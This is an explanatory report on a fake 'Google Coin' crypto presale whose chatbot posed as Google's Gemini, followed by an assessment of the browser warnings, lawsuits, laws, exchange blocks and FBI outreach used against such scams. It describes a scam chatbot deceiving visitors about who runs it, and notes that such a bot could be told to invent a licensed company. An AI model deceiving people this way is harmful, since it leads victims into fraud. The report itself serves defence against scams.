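A payment to the Google Coin site could have entered the statistics in several ways:

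| Source | When it would count the payment as involving AI |
|---|---|
| Chainalysis, May 2025 | If Chainalysis had identified the wallet and decided that its owner used AI |
| Chainalysis, January 2026 | If the ledger connected the scammers to a seller of AI tools |
| FBI | If the victim filed a complaint that mentioned AI |
| FTC total for investment scams | Never, because the total does not separate AI from other methods |

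The FBI would probably have counted a complaint as AI-related if the victim described "Gemini" as an AI assistant, even if the bot was a simple script. Chainalysis's January method would have missed a real language model if the scammers had paid for it by card. Neither approach would reliably distinguish the Google Coin chatbot from the ordinary presale pages that came before it.

Researchers could count these chatbots by surveying a large sample of fake presale sites, such as the nearly 90 related sites that Silent Push found. They could record how many sites have a chat window and test each bot for signs of a language model. Repeating the survey every few months would test Malwarebytes' prediction that chatbots on scam sites will become more common.

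## What companies and police have done against such scams

A fake presale depends on companies that have no part in the fraud, and each has a chance to interrupt it. A platform carries the advertisement, a hosting company keeps the site online, a browser displays it, and an exchange may send the victim's Bitcoin. Nobody has reported any of them stopping a Google Coin sale, so the evidence on how well they stop such scams comes from other cases.

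### Before the visitor arrives

The company that delivers a scam link has the first chance to stop it. Bawa and Parakh wrote in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* in May 2025 that AI helps Google block hundreds of millions of "scammy" search results every day. Without an estimate of how many scam results Google misses, nobody can tell whether it blocks most of them or a small share.

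Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* reports that one criminal network sent Android users 2.5 million text messages with links to its websites over two weeks in May 2026, and that users flagged 55,000 texts as spam. If all the flagged texts came from this network, people reported about one message in 45. That is plenty to identify a campaign of this size, but a presale site with a few hundred visitors might produce only a handful of reports.

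### Warnings in the browser

Google Chrome uses a service called Safe Browsing to warn people about malicious sites. Lists of known scam sites are often out of date. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reported that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. It also noted that some sites show a harmless page to scam-detection software and a different page to people. The Apple iToken scammers similarly redirected X's software to CNN's website.

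In May 2025 Google therefore began to examine suspicious pages on the user's own device, with a small version of Gemini. The check had three steps:

1. The page did something typical of a fake tech support warning, such as trying to lock the keyboard.
2. Chrome gave the page's contents to the model, which looked for signals such as the page's purpose.
3. Safe Browsing combined the model's findings with other information about the site and decided whether to show a warning.

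Nothing in Malwarebytes' description of the Google Coin site would have triggered the first step. The site's operators wanted visitors to feel safe in the belief that they were dealing with Google, not to panic about a virus.

Google announced a broader version on 20 October 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* that a Gemini model on Google's servers now analyses pages and also looks for fake antivirus and browser update scams. It assesses which brand a page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing then takes the web address's reputation into account.

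This should suit a case like Google Coin, where a site that Google didn't own displayed Google's logo. But Chrome sends a page's text to the model only if the site already shows strong signs of a scam, and Google's examples do not include fake presales. The check may also miss much of what a chatbot tells people, because its replies appear only after a visitor asks it something.

Google also introduced a milder warning for sites that it suspects but is less sure about. An invented example shows why it might want one. Suppose Chrome checks a million page visits, of which 100 lead to scams. The detector recognises 90% of the scam pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

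- **Correct warnings:** 100 × 90% = 90
- **False warnings:** 999,900 × 0.1% = about 1,000

Only about one warning in 12 is correct, even though the detector rarely misjudges a page. Showing a full-page red alert each time would hurt many honest businesses and teach people to ignore the alerts. Checking only pages that already look suspicious reduces the number of false warnings, and a milder warning makes the remaining mistakes less harmful.

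Google does not seem to have published either of the two rates in the example. Its headline claim, in the post reproduced as *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*, is that people who turn on Chrome's Enhanced Protection are "ten times safer" than those with the standard setting. Pogorelec explains that Google got this figure by comparing the average number of warnings each group saw. A detector that gave ten times as many warnings would get the same score even if most of them were wrong. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, adds that Google has not explained how it would review a mistaken verdict, which matters to owners of honest sites that get a warning.

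The new checks protect only people who have chosen Enhanced Protection. More than a billion had done so by 2025, according to Google. Everyone else benefits indirectly when Google adds newly discovered sites to its blocklist. The blocklist may work better against fake presales than against most malicious sites, because presales seem to stay online longer than 10 minutes. Silent Push's researchers, for example, had time to explore the iToken site in detail.

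### Google's suit against Outsider Enterprise

On 12 June 2026, Google filed suit in a federal court in New York against a network it calls Outsider Enterprise. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* reports that this was Google's first legal action over the misuse of Gemini for scams. The 25 defendants are unnamed, according to Techopedia.

Google alleges that the China-based network sells phishing kits through Telegram. Customers use the kits to send texts about undelivered packages or unpaid tolls, with links to fake websites that collect passwords and card details. A kit costs as little as $88 a week, according to *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026). An account of the complaint quoted in Schneier on Security's *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* mentions nearly 300 templates and instructions for building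 sites with Gemini. The sites imitated Google, YouTube and E-ZPass, a road toll system. Gemini was a programming tool in this scheme, and the victims never talked to it.

Reports differ on the network's size. Google counts 9,000 fake websites and more than a million fraudulent URLs, while Swift reports more than 1.5 million fake websites. A URL is the address of a single page, and one website can have thousands. Swift's figure is probably a count of URLs, as in the HotHardware headline *FBI And Google Crush AI Scam Ring Behind 1.59 Million Phishing URLs*.

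Google bases its claims on trademark law and RICO, a 1970 law against organised crime that also lets private parties sue. Trademark law covers the copying of Google's name and logos. RICO lets Google treat the people who write the software, sell it and send the texts as members of one criminal enterprise, so the company need not bring a separate case over each fake website.

At the same time, the FBI seized web domains, online storefronts that the network used to test its service, and a Telegram bot that sold subscriptions, according to a report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Scam Surge Prompts Google to File Lawsuit*. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that later in June a judge barred the network from using Gemini and other AI tools for text message scams. No later ruling seems to have made the news.

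The unnamed scammers in China have little reason to obey a New York judge, so court orders matter mainly because Google can show them to companies the scammers depend on, such as the registrars that sell web addresses. In an earlier case, in November 2025, Google sued the operators of a similar service called Lighthouse and said that a temporary court order had effectively shut it down within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini to build scam websites*.

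Google's lawyer gave more exact figures at a hearing, saying that two servers and 2,100 of about 2,500 domains were down (Inner City Press, 2025). That is 84% of the domains, one of the few measured results for any countermeasure of this kind. But it doesn't measure the effect on fraud, and scammers can buy new domains for a few dollars each.

The researcher Ford Merrill told Krebs on Security (2025) that Google's suit might disrupt Lighthouse only temporarily, because the business was so lucrative. Most of the phishing sites made with such kits were on the networks of the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba. Merrill thought that if the defendants failed to respond and the court granted a default judgment, Google could use it to pressure those companies.

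Seven months after the Lighthouse suit, Google was in court against Outsider Enterprise, which suggests that removing one supplier leaves the demand for phishing kits in place. The first suit didn't necessarily fail, since the new defendants may be different people and Lighthouse's customers may have lost weeks of work. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, supported the Outsider suit but was "not sure this will have any effect".

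### When closing an account helps

The Outsider case and Google Coin both involve Google's brand, but they give Google different options:

| What the scammers used | Outsider Enterprise (alleged) | Google Coin | What Google can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's name and logos | Yes | Yes | Sue over trademarks and ask other companies to take the site down |
| Gemini itself | Yes, to write website code | No evidence | Close the accounts |
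| Google's hosting services | Yes | No evidence | Delete the pages |

When a company closes a scammer's account, any chatbot running on that account stops replying immediately, because the company's model generates every reply. The scammer can connect the chat window to another company's model, or to a freely downloadable one that requires no account, but visitors who were in the middle of a conversation may have left by then. Closing a Gemini account doesn't disable a web page that Gemini has already written, because the finished code runs without the model.

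Google can't stop a fake Gemini chatbot by closing an account if the scammer used only the Gemini name. If the Google Coin bot was a script, there was no AI account to close. If it ran on another company's model, that company could have closed the account, but Google would first have had to find out which company it was.

The company behind the model would have the best evidence, because it could see the standing instructions that told the bot to call itself Gemini and sell a Google cryptocurrency. Few honest customers would write such instructions, so searching for similar ones might find other bots like this before anyone lost money.

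OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the abuse they detect. In June 2025 OpenAI described a probably Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering high pay for trivial online tasks. The scammers then asked the recruits for money. Two months later Anthropic described a Telegram bot for romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence. In both cases AI helped scammers write to their victims, which is similar to what workers in the scam compounds described to Gressel and colleagues. The companies choose which cases to publish, so these examples of what scammers have tried can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

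### The law on fake assistants

The Google Coin site almost certainly broke the law in the United States. Besides general laws against fraud, an FTC rule in force since April 2024 prohibits businesses from posing as another company or falsely claiming its endorsement. The FTC can ask a court for penalties and refunds under the rule, but this is of little use until someone identifies the scammers and finds money to recover.

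Since 2019, California law has prohibited sellers from misleading people about whether they are talking to a bot in order to make a sale. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The Google Coin bot would have passed this test, because it introduced itself as "your AI assistant", although it falsely claimed to be Google's. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, most people who realised that their adviser was an AI had accepted its false answer anyway, so a clearer label would probably not have deterred many visitors.

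A rule that made every chatbot name its operator would address the right question, who runs the chatbot, but a scammer would falsely name Google. Laws like these restrain companies that want to stay in business, but against an anonymous scammer they mostly give hosting companies, registrars and AI providers a clear reason to act.

Google supports seven anti-scam bills in Congress. One, the Stop SCAMS Act, would create a national strategy that brings together police, government and industry. This could shorten the time between one company recognising a scam and others blocking it, which may do more good than another prohibition.

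### Stopping the payment

An exchange is the last company that can stop a Bitcoin payment. Before it sends a customer's money, it can check the destination against a list of wallet addresses it has linked to scams.

The fake Elon Musk scam that Arntz described in November 2026 is direct evidence that an exchange can intervene in time, which no warning on a web page can guarantee. But the $4.7 million in payments that Coinbase says it blocked may overstate how much customers saved. A customer who tries to send the same $10,000 three times makes $30,000 in attempted payments. Another customer may move the money to a private wallet and pay the scammer from there. To judge how well the block worked, an outsider would also need to know how much the scammers received from other exchanges and wallets.

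The method also works only if the exchange knows the address. Any exchange could have blocked the six Google Coin addresses after Malwarebytes published them, but it is unknown whether any did. The operators of the iToken sites used new wallets for each site, so an exchange would have to identify and block new addresses each time. An exchange could instead look for unusual behaviour, such as a customer suddenly sending most of their savings to an address with no history, but a $395 order for Google Coins would not have stood out in this way.

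### Warning people who have already paid

In 2024 the FBI launched Operation Level Up, which identifies people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. According to the FBI announcement reproduced by HSToday, the FBI has notified more than 8,000 victims through the operation and reduced losses by more than $500 million.

Dividing the two figures gives about $62,500 per person. That is plausible, since the average loss in the FBI's investment fraud complaints for 2025 was $118,500. But the $500 million can't be a measurement in the ordinary sense, because nobody can observe what the victims would have lost if the FBI had not contacted them. For each person, the saving is:

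**Saving = further loss without the warning − further loss after the warning**

The FBI can ask victims about the second amount, but it has to estimate the first, and the announcement gives no method. For example, a victim might have $100,000 left in savings when the FBI calls, and then stop paying. If the victim would otherwise have sent all of it, the warning saved $100,000. If the victim would have become suspicious after sending another $20,000, it saved $20,000. Both assumptions are reasonable, but one gives an estimate five times the other.

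The FBI could better estimate what victims would have paid without its intervention by looking at how much similar victims paid in the weeks before it reached them. Even if the true savings were a fifth of the current estimate, the operation would still have saved $100 million.

The programme reaches a minority of victims. The 8,000 people it has notified since 2024 equal about 11% of the investment fraud complaints that the FBI received in 2025 alone, and many victims never complain.

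Warning victims also works best against scams that take money repeatedly over weeks or months, as romance-baiting scams do. Someone who bought 100 Google Coins once and waited for the listing date had already lost the whole $395. A warning could still have stopped a second order, which the site's bonuses encouraged.

### Testing the advice to visitors

The remaining defence is for visitors to check the platform themselves. Malwarebytes recommends asking the chatbot which legal entity runs the platform, which regulator oversees it and where the company is registered. This worked on the Google Coin bot, which refused to answer. It would fail if a scammer added one line to the bot's instructions telling it to invent a company and a licence number, so Malwarebytes also tells readers to verify any answer they get.

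A visitor should find the regulator's register independently, because a link from the chatbot could lead to a fake one. A match in the real register is not enough, because scammers sometimes use the name and number of a genuine firm. To rule this out, the visitor can contact the firm through the details in the register and ask whether it runs the site.

A quicker way to check Google Coin was to look for the offer on Google's official website, as Malwarebytes advises for any offer that mentions a company. If Google had a cryptocurrency, it would sell it or at least announce it there. A better chatbot would not help the scammers pass this check, because it does not depend on anything the chatbot says. The check works less well for a token from an unknown company, whose official website may itself be the scam.

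The other advice varies in strength:

- **Distrust specific returns.** Malwarebytes writes that no legitimate investment product promises a specific future price. This is slightly too broad, because a government bond promises to repay a fixed sum on a fixed date. But no honest seller promises that a new token will rise sevenfold. A scammer could get around the rule by having the bot say that the price "could" reach $27.55.
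- **Distrust urgency.** This sign is weak on its own, since genuine token sales have deadlines too.
- **Search for the name with "scam" or "review".** A warning is a good reason to stop. Finding nothing is no reassurance, because a site that opened yesterday may not have had time to attract complaints.
- **Use software that blocks scam sites.** This may help, but Malwarebytes offers no figures on how many new scam sites its free tool catches.

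Someone who follows only one of these suggestions should check the company's official website before the chatbot can persuade them.

US victims can report the fraud to their local police, the FTC and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Those who paid from an exchange account should also tell the exchange, which can block other customers from sending money to the same address. A useful report includes the site's web address, the wallet address, the time and amount of the payment, and screenshots of the chat. Victims should save these quickly, as the site may soon disappear. They should also be wary of anyone who offers to recover the money for a fee, because scammers often target the same people twice.
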